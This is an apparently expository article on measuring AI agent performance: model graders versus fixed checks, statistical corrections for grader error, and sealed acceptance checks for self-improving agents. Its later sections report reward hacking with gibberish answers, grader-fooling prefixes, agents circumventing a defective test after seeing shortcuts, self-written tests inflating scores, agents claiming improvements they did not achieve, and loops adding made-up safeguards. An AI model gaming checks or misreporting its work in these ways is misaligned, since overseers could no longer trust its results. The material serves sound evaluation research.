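The generated program did poorly on ScienceBoard because the model wrote it without looking at the software, and the program sometimes searched in the wrong place. WebArena's programs have a different weakness. The people who wrote them knew the websites but did not foresee every valid answer. A single model judge can miss anything that the last screen doesn't show. In one AndroidWorld run, the agent had to record one video and recorded three. Both simpler methods passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media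 store. In another, the agent built a playback queue correctly, but this could be confirmed only in the app's database, and both simpler methods marked the run as a failure.

Access to stored data also reduced abstentions. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it had access only to the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. The number of false passes stayed at three.

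At an abstention rate of 18%, the refund shop would have 1,800 undecided conversations a week, too many for employees to read in full. But the shop designed its own database, so it can write the query for the refund table once instead of having a model find the table. That should lower the abstention rate. The shop can then use the model only for questions that the query can't answer.

### Rules and models marking mathematics

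Mathematics is a simpler test because each problem has a known answer, and the check only has to decide whether the submitted answer equals it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based programs on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four collections. When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a difficult collection. For example, a program can reject "180 minutes" when the stored answer is "3 hours".

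Recall was lower for stronger models, which solved problems whose answers can take more complicated forms. Stronger agents similarly exposed the grading faults in CORE-Bench.

Huang and colleagues then had a small model recheck the rejected answers. This raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%. The shop could check its agent's messages in the same order, with a program accepting the refusals that contain the standard wording and a model grader reading the rest.

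The researchers also used these checks to train another model by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each answer that the check accepts. Extra training had made one small grader more accurate on the stored answers. After about 450 training steps, however, the model being trained began producing answers such as a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which this grader accepted. Rewards rose while the quality of the answers fell. The grader's accuracy on stored answers had not revealed this weakness.

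The researchers also tested such tricks directly. Wrong answers with a prefix such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" fooled the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B 30.2% of the time, but the larger general model Qwen2.5-72B only 1.3% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of wrong answers that used another trick. A classifier-like grader that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning resisted nearly all the tricks, and the model trained with it showed no sign of cheating.

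More recent evidence supports the same conclusion for mathematics but also gives reason not to generalize it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in checks used for training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

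Gupta and Joshi conclude that a check's tendency to pass wrong work or fail correct work depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. Tests for code usually err by accepting wrong programs, but 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak ones were defective and rejected the reference solution. Veritas also had a problem with false fails. One rule-based math program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. One model grader accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

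A grader's error rate can also change with the work it grades. In one study in the review, a grader without access to the correct answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one.

### What the reference verdicts are worth

AgentRewardBench calculates its figures as if the experts were always right. When a second expert labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. Microsoft's annotator, however, disputed eight of the 30 successful runs that Rosset and colleagues rechecked. In one of the eight, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

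Eight of 30 is 27%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. Some disputes may also reflect a difference in how Microsoft defines success rather than an oversight.

Even so, the possible effect on the comparison is large. If 27% of the 295 runs marked successful were really failures, that would be 79 runs. If the official programs rejected all 79, their recall would be 76%, not 56%. If they instead rejected the same share of the 79 as of the rest, recall would stay at 56% and precision would drop to 61%. The GPT-4o grader's precision would fall to between 47% and 62% whichever runs were mislabeled, because it rejected only 50 of the 295. The annotator did not review runs that the experts had marked as failures, so the number of successes mislabeled as failures is unknown.

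The reference verdicts used to score VeriCUA have the opposite weakness, since they come from fixed checks that can reject good work. Sun and colleagues estimate that the official program was wrong in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld. Correcting those verdicts would lower VeriCUA's false-pass rate on OSWorld from 13.9% to about 5%. The same correction would probably help the other two methods.

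In a separate audit of 814 recorded runs, VeriCUA contradicted the official verdict 81 times. A model from another family then judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA in 51 cases and with the official program in 20, and could not decide the other 10. This is good evidence that the official programs make mistakes, but it doesn't give their error rate, because the model received at most ten screenshots per run and judged only the disagreements. The audit didn't recheck any bad runs that both VeriCUA and the official program had passed.

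The mathematics study used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Across 1,000 answers, their agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of 0.93. This result shows that a model can be a good reference for whether two answers are equal, but it doesn't justify using one to decide whether a customer received a fair explanation.

The shop should have two employees independently label the same random sample and report how often their labels match. The sample should include conversations on which every check gave the same verdict, because rereading only the disputed ones would miss mistakes shared by all the checks.

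### Errors by type of task

The table covers the tasks in these comparisons. Better models should reduce some of the errors in the last column, but not those caused by missing evidence.

| Type of task | Typical errors of fixed or generated programs | Typical errors of model graders |
|---|---|---|
| One definite result in familiar software, such as a refund row | Few of either kind | Few of either kind |
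| Several steps in the same software | False fails, probably because one unmet condition rejects the run | Both kinds, as details get lost in a long run |
| A short reply in words | False fails on correct answers with different wording | False passes when the agent misreports what it did |
| A change in an unfamiliar application | Both kinds, when the program looks in the wrong place | Both kinds, when the final screen doesn't show the result |
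| A mathematical answer with a known solution | False fails on equivalent forms, and almost no false passes | False passes, including on meaningless answers, and some false fails |

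## Calculating how much a verdict is worth

To test Arkeus's claim that a single fixture always outweighs a model's self-assessment, the shop needs to know how far each verdict should move its estimate, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. It compares how often faulty runs get a given verdict with how often good runs get it:

likelihood ratio = P(verdict | faulty run) / P(verdict | good run)

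Multiplying the odds that a run is faulty by this ratio gives the odds after the verdict. If an agent reports success after every run, its ratio is 1, because faulty and good runs get the same verdict. Its reports therefore leave the odds unchanged, however many there are, so Arkeus is right about self-graders of this kind.

Other graders do carry information. Suppose the shop has improved its grader, which now flags 70% of faulty runs and clears 95% of good ones, and that 4.6% of the agent's runs are faulty. (All figures for the shop in this section are invented.)

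| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the run is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 4.6% |
| Flagged | 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 | 40% |
| Cleared | 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32 | 1.5% |

An employee who reads 100 flagged conversations will find about 40 faulty ones, compared with about five in 100 random conversations.

If the grader's errors were independent, clearing the same run five times would multiply the odds by 0.32⁵, or about 0.003. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated verdicts add little when a grader's errors are correlated, so the combined ratio may stay close to 0.32.

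The value of a fixture depends on what the shop wants to know. The old refund agent paid twice in 16 of 20 replays of the blender timeout. A clean replay therefore has a 20% chance without a repair and a 100% chance with a perfect one, so one clean replay favors the repair by a likelihood ratio of 5. Any number of empty success reports would be weaker evidence. But the same replay is almost useless for estimating how many of the week's 10,000 conversations went wrong. A fallible grader that reads all of them provides a good deal of evidence about that, so Arkeus's "always" is too strong.

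### What a series of passes rules out

Fixtures can also say something about the overall failure rate, provided the shop draws the cases at random from its traffic. If the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

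The 3 in the 3/*n* bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 50 passes with no failures, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%, and after 300, below about 1%. A single pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. If one of the *n* cases fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only 70%, the bound after *n* passes is 3/(0.7n), or about 4.3/n.

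Hand-picked fixtures give no such bound, because the agent may fail on them at a different rate than it does in traffic. Suppose 5% of conversations involve two customers with the same name, and the agent gets all of these wrong. It could still pass 300 hand-picked examples if nobody thought to include such a case, and the formula would wrongly put the failure rate below 1%. A random sample of 300 conversations has only about a one in five million chance of including none of these cases. Hand-picking can also make the agent look worse than it is, for example when the fixtures are past incidents, which are harder than ordinary traffic.

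*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running the same examples again reduces only the prediction noise. That is enough when only those questions matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. It is also enough for the blender incident if the shop only wants to know whether that mistake will recur.

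### Correcting the observed rate

The grader flags 8% of the refund agent's conversations. That isn't the share of faulty conversations, because some flags are false alarms and some faulty runs have no flag. The correction needs the grader's sensitivity, the share of faulty runs it flags, and its specificity, the share of good runs it clears. (Most papers on model graders count a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two names but leaves the formula the same.) Flags come from both kinds of run:

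observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. For the refund agent, it gives:

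(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.65 ≈ 4.6%

Of 800 flags in a week, about 323 are therefore real and 477 are false alarms. The grader also misses about 139 faulty conversations.

Suppose the grader clears only 92% of good runs. The numerator becomes 0.08 + 0.92 − 1 = 0, so the estimate is also 0. This grader would flag a flawless agent's runs just as often. A three-point difference in specificity therefore changes the estimate from about 460 faulty conversations a week to none.

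This grader's raw rate overstates the share of faulty runs when the true share is below about 14% and understates it above that. If an update raised the true share from 5% to 30%, the raw rate would rise only from 8.3% to 24.5%, understating the damage.

### How many labels a verdict replaces

Suppose for now that the shop knows the grader's error rates exactly. The variance of an estimate, which measures how much it would change from sample to sample, then shows how much information each run contributes. Lower variance means more information. For *n* runs:

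- labelled by employees: 0.046 × 0.954 / n ≈ 0.044 / n
- graded by the model: 0.08 × 0.92 / (0.65² × n) ≈ 0.174 / n

A graded run therefore carries 0.044 / 0.174, or about a quarter, of the information in a labelled run. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity, and these lead to the same ratio. So 10,000 graded conversations give about as much information as 2,500 labelled ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty runs is 3.8% to 5.4%.

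In practice, the shop has to measure the grader's error rates, which adds uncertainty. Suppose its calibration set contains 100 good runs, of which the grader cleared 95, and 30 faulty runs, of which it flagged 21. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which accounts for this added uncertainty, runs from 0 to about 10%. Most of that width comes from the five false alarms, because another sample of 100 good runs might easily have produced two or eight. Grading another 10,000 conversations would therefore hardly narrow the interval.

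The shop might get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader and counting the faulty runs in a random labelled sample. With the same number of random labels, the corrected estimate has about three times the variance of that count. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven graders they tested would have given a more precise corrected estimate than the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to help.

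### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts from the labelled runs and uses the grader only to adjust for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

Suppose employees label 200 random conversations and find nine faulty ones, or 4.5%. The grader flags 8.5% of these 200 but only 8.0% of the week's other conversations. The sample therefore contains slightly too many suspicious conversations, and probably slightly too many faulty ones. The method lowers the estimate accordingly:

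estimate = faulty share in labelled sample + w × (flagged share elsewhere − flagged share in labelled sample)

The original method sets the weight *w* to 1, which gives 4.5% + (8.0% − 8.5%) = 4.0%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. For this grader, that weight is about 0.38, so the estimate is 4.3%. With a weight of 1, the estimate would be less precise than one based on the 200 labels alone.

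Even with the best weight, the gain is small. The 95% interval shrinks from about ±2.9 percentage points to ±2.5, as if employees had labelled 266 conversations instead of 200. The verdicts add less here than in the calculation where 10,000 of them were worth 2,500 labels, because that calculation assumed known error rates. Here, the shop has to learn how the verdicts relate to the truth from the same 200 labels.

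The labelled conversations also need to be a random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the statistics tool evalstats, describes non-random labelling as a known cause of failure in prediction-powered inference. If employees labelled only conversations that led to complaints, the method would adjust the estimate to fit those conversations rather than the whole week's. The shop can label more of the flagged runs, but it must then record each run's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

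### The twice-the-data limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this kind of gain. If a grader is wrong at least as often as the agent it grades, its verdicts can at most double the value of the labels, however many runs it grades.

The theorem assumes that each label and verdict is either pass or fail, that employees label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the runs. The grader must agree with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds. The refund shop meets these conditions, since its grader agrees with the employees on 93.8% of runs and the agent succeeds on 95.4%.

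The proof begins with the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard theorem that gives the lowest variance any unbiased estimate can have. Dorner and colleagues treat the agent's success rate and the grader's two error rates as unknown. They calculate how much information the labelled and graded runs contain about all three, and find that prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches the bound exactly. No cleverer unbiased method can beat it. Its gain, measured as the factor by which it stretches the labels, is at most:

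1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between labels and verdicts. For the refund grader, ρ² is about 0.25, so the limit is 1.34.

The rest of the proof bounds ρ² from above for a grader that errs at least as often as the agent. ρ² is highest when the grader catches every failure and its only errors are false alarms. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, such a grader raises false alarms in at least another 1%, so at most half its flags are correct. As failures become rarer, the highest possible ρ² approaches 0.5 but never exceeds it, so 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

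In experiments, the gains were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor stayed below 2 except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the theorem depends on the grader's error rate relative to the agent's, not on the grader's absolute capability. A stronger grader therefore brings no gain here if the agents improve as quickly.

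The limit is higher when grading is easier than doing the work. If the grader makes a quarter as many mistakes as the agent, the limit is 8. A grader with access to the payment ledger might reach that level when checking refunds. Sampling different types of conversation separately can also help a little, though Dorner and colleagues rarely saw factors above 2 within a single type when the grader and the agent were both strong models.

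The theorem also applies only to estimating an average, so it doesn't limit how useful a grader is for finding faulty runs. The shop's grader raises the number of faulty runs an employee finds in every 100 reviewed from five to 40.

### Which correction to report

Chen and colleagues compared the correction methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They kept the human votes for a random 10% of comparisons and hid the rest. A 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 90% of repeated trials, but in some cases the intervals from the graders' raw verdicts contained it in none of them.

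| Method | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ and equivalent methods | 27 to 30 points |

A Rogan–Gladen interval this wide covers most of the possible range. But even PPI++ helped little here. With only 41 to 49 votes per pair, simply counting the votes would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points, so these graders did not visibly reduce the labelling needed.

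Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when a team reuses a calibration set. Suppose a sale brings in unusual orders and doubles the refund agent's failure rate. Prediction-powered inference would give a misleading estimate if it used last month's labels, because it assumes that the labelled runs represent the current ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

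That assumption often fails when a team compares two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one calibration set for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made the error worse because the grader did little better than chance on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a sum of 1 is chance.

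PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still excluded the true difference. Changing the formula is not enough to correct the errors of a grader this weak.

If the shop wants to compare two versions of its agent, it should therefore label runs from both. Grader bias cancels out in the comparison only if it affects both scores equally, which it won't if the grader favors one version's writing style. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

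Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from the same model. The report should also give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, each with its own interval. For the shop, the result could read "4.3% faulty, 95% interval 1.8% to 6.8%, from 200 random labels and 9,800 model verdicts". Reporting only "The grader passed 92%" would omit the estimated fault rate, its interval and the number of labels used.

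### Repeated trials

Anthropic describes two ways to summarize repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

With a success rate of 75% and three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k suits work where someone can discard the failed attempts, such as proposing several patches and keeping the one that passes sound tests. The refund agent should be evaluated with pass^k, because a later success doesn't undo a payment to the wrong person.

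These formulas apply to one task at a time. Suppose an agent's average success rate on a suite is 75%. If it has a 75% chance of passing each task, the suite's pass^3 is 42%. But if it always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, pass^3 and pass@3 are both 75%. The shop should calculate the measure for each task and then average the results, because an agent that fails unpredictably can have the same average success rate as one that always fails the same tasks.

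Pass@k also magnifies false passes. Suppose the agent can never complete a certain task, but the grader wrongly passes 30% of its attempts. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the task would look almost solved.

### Signal and noise in a test suite

A suite is useful for choosing between versions only if their scores differ by more than chance would explain. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by the average of those scores.

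Developers often train small models on different datasets, then use the best dataset for a large model. A benchmark's ratio of signal to noise helps predict whether these small experiments will give the right answer. Across the benchmarks tested, the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in how often the small models' ranking matched the large models' ranking. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor, because a benchmark with widely spread scores can still be too erratic to use, and a very steady one may give every model nearly the same score.

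The refund shop doesn't train models, but it can measure noise by running one version of its agent several times. If its versions score between 72% and 84%, and repeated runs of one version have a standard deviation of 3 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 12 / 3 = 4. This ratio leaves out data noise because every run uses the same examples.

Wang gives a rule of thumb that includes both kinds of noise. When two models each answer the same *N* questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to:

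√(s(1 − s) / N)

Here *s* is the success rate of one of the models. With 50 golden examples and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points, so two versions must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A repair that raises the score from 80% to 86% would probably go undetected.

The shop can detect smaller differences by giving both versions the same cases, comparing them case by case, and averaging several attempts at each. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that these steps reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps a lot because most of the noise in typical comparisons comes from answers to the same case varying between attempts. After that noise is averaged away, only more cases can make the comparison more precise, and the result applies to the shop's customers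 only if the cases resemble their requests.

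## Deciding which changes to keep when an agent rewrites itself

Some agents use verdicts to change themselves. Suppose the refund agent rewrites its own instructions every night. It reads the day's failed conversations, proposes an edit, and runs a check that compares the edited version with the current one. If the edited version passes, it talks to customers the next day and becomes the starting point for the next night's edit.

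*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a successful loop of this kind by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model improves on a single measure of quality, which the agent cannot edit. The agent kept about 20 of 700 edits, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11%.

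### How errors accumulate

A check that wrongly accepts an edit does more damage than one that wrongly passes a single refund, because every later conversation uses the edit and every later edit builds on it.

Chance alone can make a useless edit look like an improvement. In a hypothetical example, repeated runs of one version have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the agent tries 20 edits that have no effect, running each once. The best of the 20 will score about 5.6 points too high on average, so an agent that keeps the highest-scoring edit will keep a useless one and record an improvement.

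Losses too small to detect can also add up. *Regimes* (2026) notes that a series of edits can leave an agent no better than it was partway through, even if no single edit made it measurably worse. If a check allows a hypothetical 5% drop at each step, ten steps could lower the score by about 40%, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To prevent this, the shop can compare each candidate with the best earlier version as well as the current one.

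Judging edits on a small set of tasks makes mistakes more likely, because most edits affect few tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the most successful edit to a coding agent made it solve 24 of 128 tasks more often and 11 less often, and left 93 unchanged. A random sample of ten of the 128 tasks would include at least as many that got worse as improved more than a third of the time.

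A check can also measure the wrong thing. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies loops that add safeguards and never remove any. The model proposing edits sometimes adds a safeguard against a failure it made up. A check that measures only whether failures have stopped cannot penalize this. For example, the refund agent could start demanding a photograph of every returned kettle, and the check would accept the edit however much it annoyed customers.

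Accepted errors may spread by example too. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports on experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which coding agents faced a defective test they had been told not to circumvent. Among agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and identified the defective test in all 84 trials where it saw a shortcut. An agent that reads its own history of accepted edits may copy shortcuts in a similar way.

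### Ten rounds of self-written tests

The problem gets worse when the agent also writes the test. Such a test looks like a fixture, but the agent can raise its score by changing either the test or its work.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far these scores can drift from real performance. Seven models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, starting from a weak program and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers measured each final program's real performance over 30 hidden games and never showed the model the results.

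The final self-score was at least 0.70 in all 35 pairs of model and game, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score on every game, although its program scored no points in Seaquest and lost 21–0 in Pong.

"Worse than random" overstates some of these failures. Six of the 15 are Pong programs that scored −21, the lowest possible score, while random play scores −20.7. The hidden games also behaved differently from the ones the models could test on. For example, a hidden game could repeat an action instead of using the program's next one. The gap therefore comes from both bad tests and conditions the models couldn't have known about. A shop would face both problems, since real customers do things that the agent's imagined customers don't.

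Some models never found a working strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, one DeepSeek program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while nearly all its self-written tests kept passing.

### Test rules, rollback and a sealed check

Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on Breakout. One rule let the model make its tests stricter but never weaker, and another required the program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of six models finished with a lower real score than with no protection. A model can satisfy the first rule by adding strict tests of unrepresentative situations, and a badly damaged program can still satisfy the second by beating the trivial baseline.

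Their own method, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), keeps the model's tests for debugging but doesn't let them decide which version survives. A fixed program plays hidden games with both the current version and the candidate. These are different games from the ones that measure final performance. The program accepts the candidate if:

candidate's score ≥ current version's score − tolerance

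The tolerance is the larger of a set fraction of the current score and a fixed minimum. The only feedback the model gets is whether the program accepted the edit. A rejection restores both the old program and the old tests.

The table gives average Breakout scores over three runs. The human reference score is 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Rollback on self-tests | Sealed check | Sealed check, scores revealed |
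|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |

The sealed check did best or tied for best with every model. But three runs are very few, and Doubao's best and worst runs with the sealed check were 52 points apart. The methods also didn't all get the same number of proposals, so some of the gain could have come from extra attempts.

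A smaller experiment with four models gave every method an equal number of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with rollback based on the model's own tests, and 15.4 with the sealed check. Rollback achieved about 80% of the sealed check's gain. In the main experiment, the same rollback had gained nothing on average across the five models that finished. The two results differ too much to give a reliable estimate of what sealing adds to rollback.

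The smaller experiment does show that the gain came from preventing later losses. All three methods reached similar peaks, but programs without rollback lost an average of 6.9 points between their best version and their last. Programs with either kind of rollback lost about half a point.

Revealing the sealed check's scores after a rejection lowered the final result for five of the six models, although more than half of the total loss came from Doubao. Scores are riskier than verdicts, possibly because they can reveal more about the check. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, while a score out of 50 has 51 possible values and carries up to 5.7 bits. A list of which cases failed carries up to 50 bits.

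On three other games, the sealed check improved the final score in nine of 12 comparisons and tied in two. But in one longer run, it wrongly accepted a version whose score on the check had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further damage but left the agent with the worse version. All these results come from short game-playing programs, which are much simpler than a customer-service agent.

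### A limit on what visible evidence can decide

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for any check that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the check rejects a harmless edit (a false rejection), and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one (a false acceptance). P₊ and P₋ describe how likely each possible piece of evidence is after a harmless edit and after a harmful one. Then:

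α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same event. It is 0 if harmless and harmful edits are equally likely to produce any given evidence, and 1 if the evidence is always enough to tell them apart.

A check accepts evidence in some set A and rejects the rest, so α = 1 − P₊(A) and β = P₋(A). Their sum is 1 − (P₊(A) − P₋(A)). The difference in brackets is at most TV by definition, so α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

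In an invented example, the agent's self-written tests all pass after 95% of harmless edits and 90% of harmful ones, and the check uses only whether they all pass. The total variation distance (TV) between the results for harmless and harmful edits is 0.05, so the false rejection and false acceptance rates must add up to at least 95%. If the check accepts an edit whenever all the tests pass, it rejects 5% of harmless edits and accepts 90% of harmful ones. Rejecting more edits would lower the false acceptance rate, but it would raise the false rejection rate by at least as much.

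The Atari experiments didn't measure the distance, and the bound doesn't show that an agent's visible evidence is always this poor. A refund agent that can query the payment ledger, for example, has excellent evidence about whether a payment went through. The bound also doesn't show that SEAL is the smallest or only remedy. Hidden evidence helps only if it separates good edits from bad ones, and not all of it does.

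*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) measured both kinds of error in a small pilot. An agent edited a website to attract more signups, and a simulator the agent could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its edits brought no gain. The table compares three ways of deciding which edits to keep, each tested in three runs of six cycles.

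| What decided | Edits without a gain: accepted | Edits with a gain: rejected | Best signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and edits | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated signups | 0%, by definition | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The error rates for the agent's own claim add up to 100%, the same as for a coin toss. The stronger model's error rates add up to 77.5%. Its reasons were plausible, but it couldn't predict how visitors would react. For example, it approved a new banner and a list of benefits that made the page heavier, and signups fell by 23. When the goal was a written list of requirements for the page, the same model made no errors.

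Judging edits by a narrow measure also causes mistakes. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted seven more signups. The model rejected the edit because it would let in unverified users, and the model may well have been right.

Park and Choi found little harm in revealing scores to the agent. It reached 113.0 signups when it saw the scores and 110.0 when it learned only the verdict. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Atari results, because signups were the actual goal in this experiment, while SEAL's hidden games were a small sample of the conditions that mattered. A program can improve on a sample without improving in general. The agent also had little time to exploit a score, since the experiment ran for only six cycles.

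### When the evaluator changes too

A fixed check can become too easy, and some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets model graders evolve along with the agents they grade.

One system divides its search into periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen grader judges every agent while the system tests possible new graders. A new grader replaces the old one at the end of the epoch only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. If the grader changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because scores from different graders are not comparable.

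The comparison estimates each grader's accuracy cautiously, as the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution, so a few lucky verdicts are unlikely to make a grader win. A grader that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of 64%, while one that is right on 90 of 100 gets about 84%.

When Iacob and colleagues turned off replacement, the fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the paper-writing agent's test papers, but it matched people's decisions on only 78.2% of the labelled papers. With replacement and the system's other safeguards, the final reviewer matched 95.0%, with a margin of about 10 points. The system had used those same labelled papers to select reviewers, so both percentages may be too high.

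The evidence that the system produces better agents is also thin in places. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, its agent passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with fixed evaluation, a difference of two tasks.

This approach is fairly compatible with a sealed check. The graders change, but the labelled examples stay the same, and agents cannot edit the program that compares graders. The model that edits the agents is never given the results used to decide which agents to keep.

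### A separate evaluating agent

In a 2026 account of long coding runs, Anthropic describes splitting the work among three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests it in a browser. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the stage failed and the generator received a detailed explanation.

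Three agents working this way built a game-making program that produced playable games, while a single agent's program produced games whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version cost over 20 times as much.

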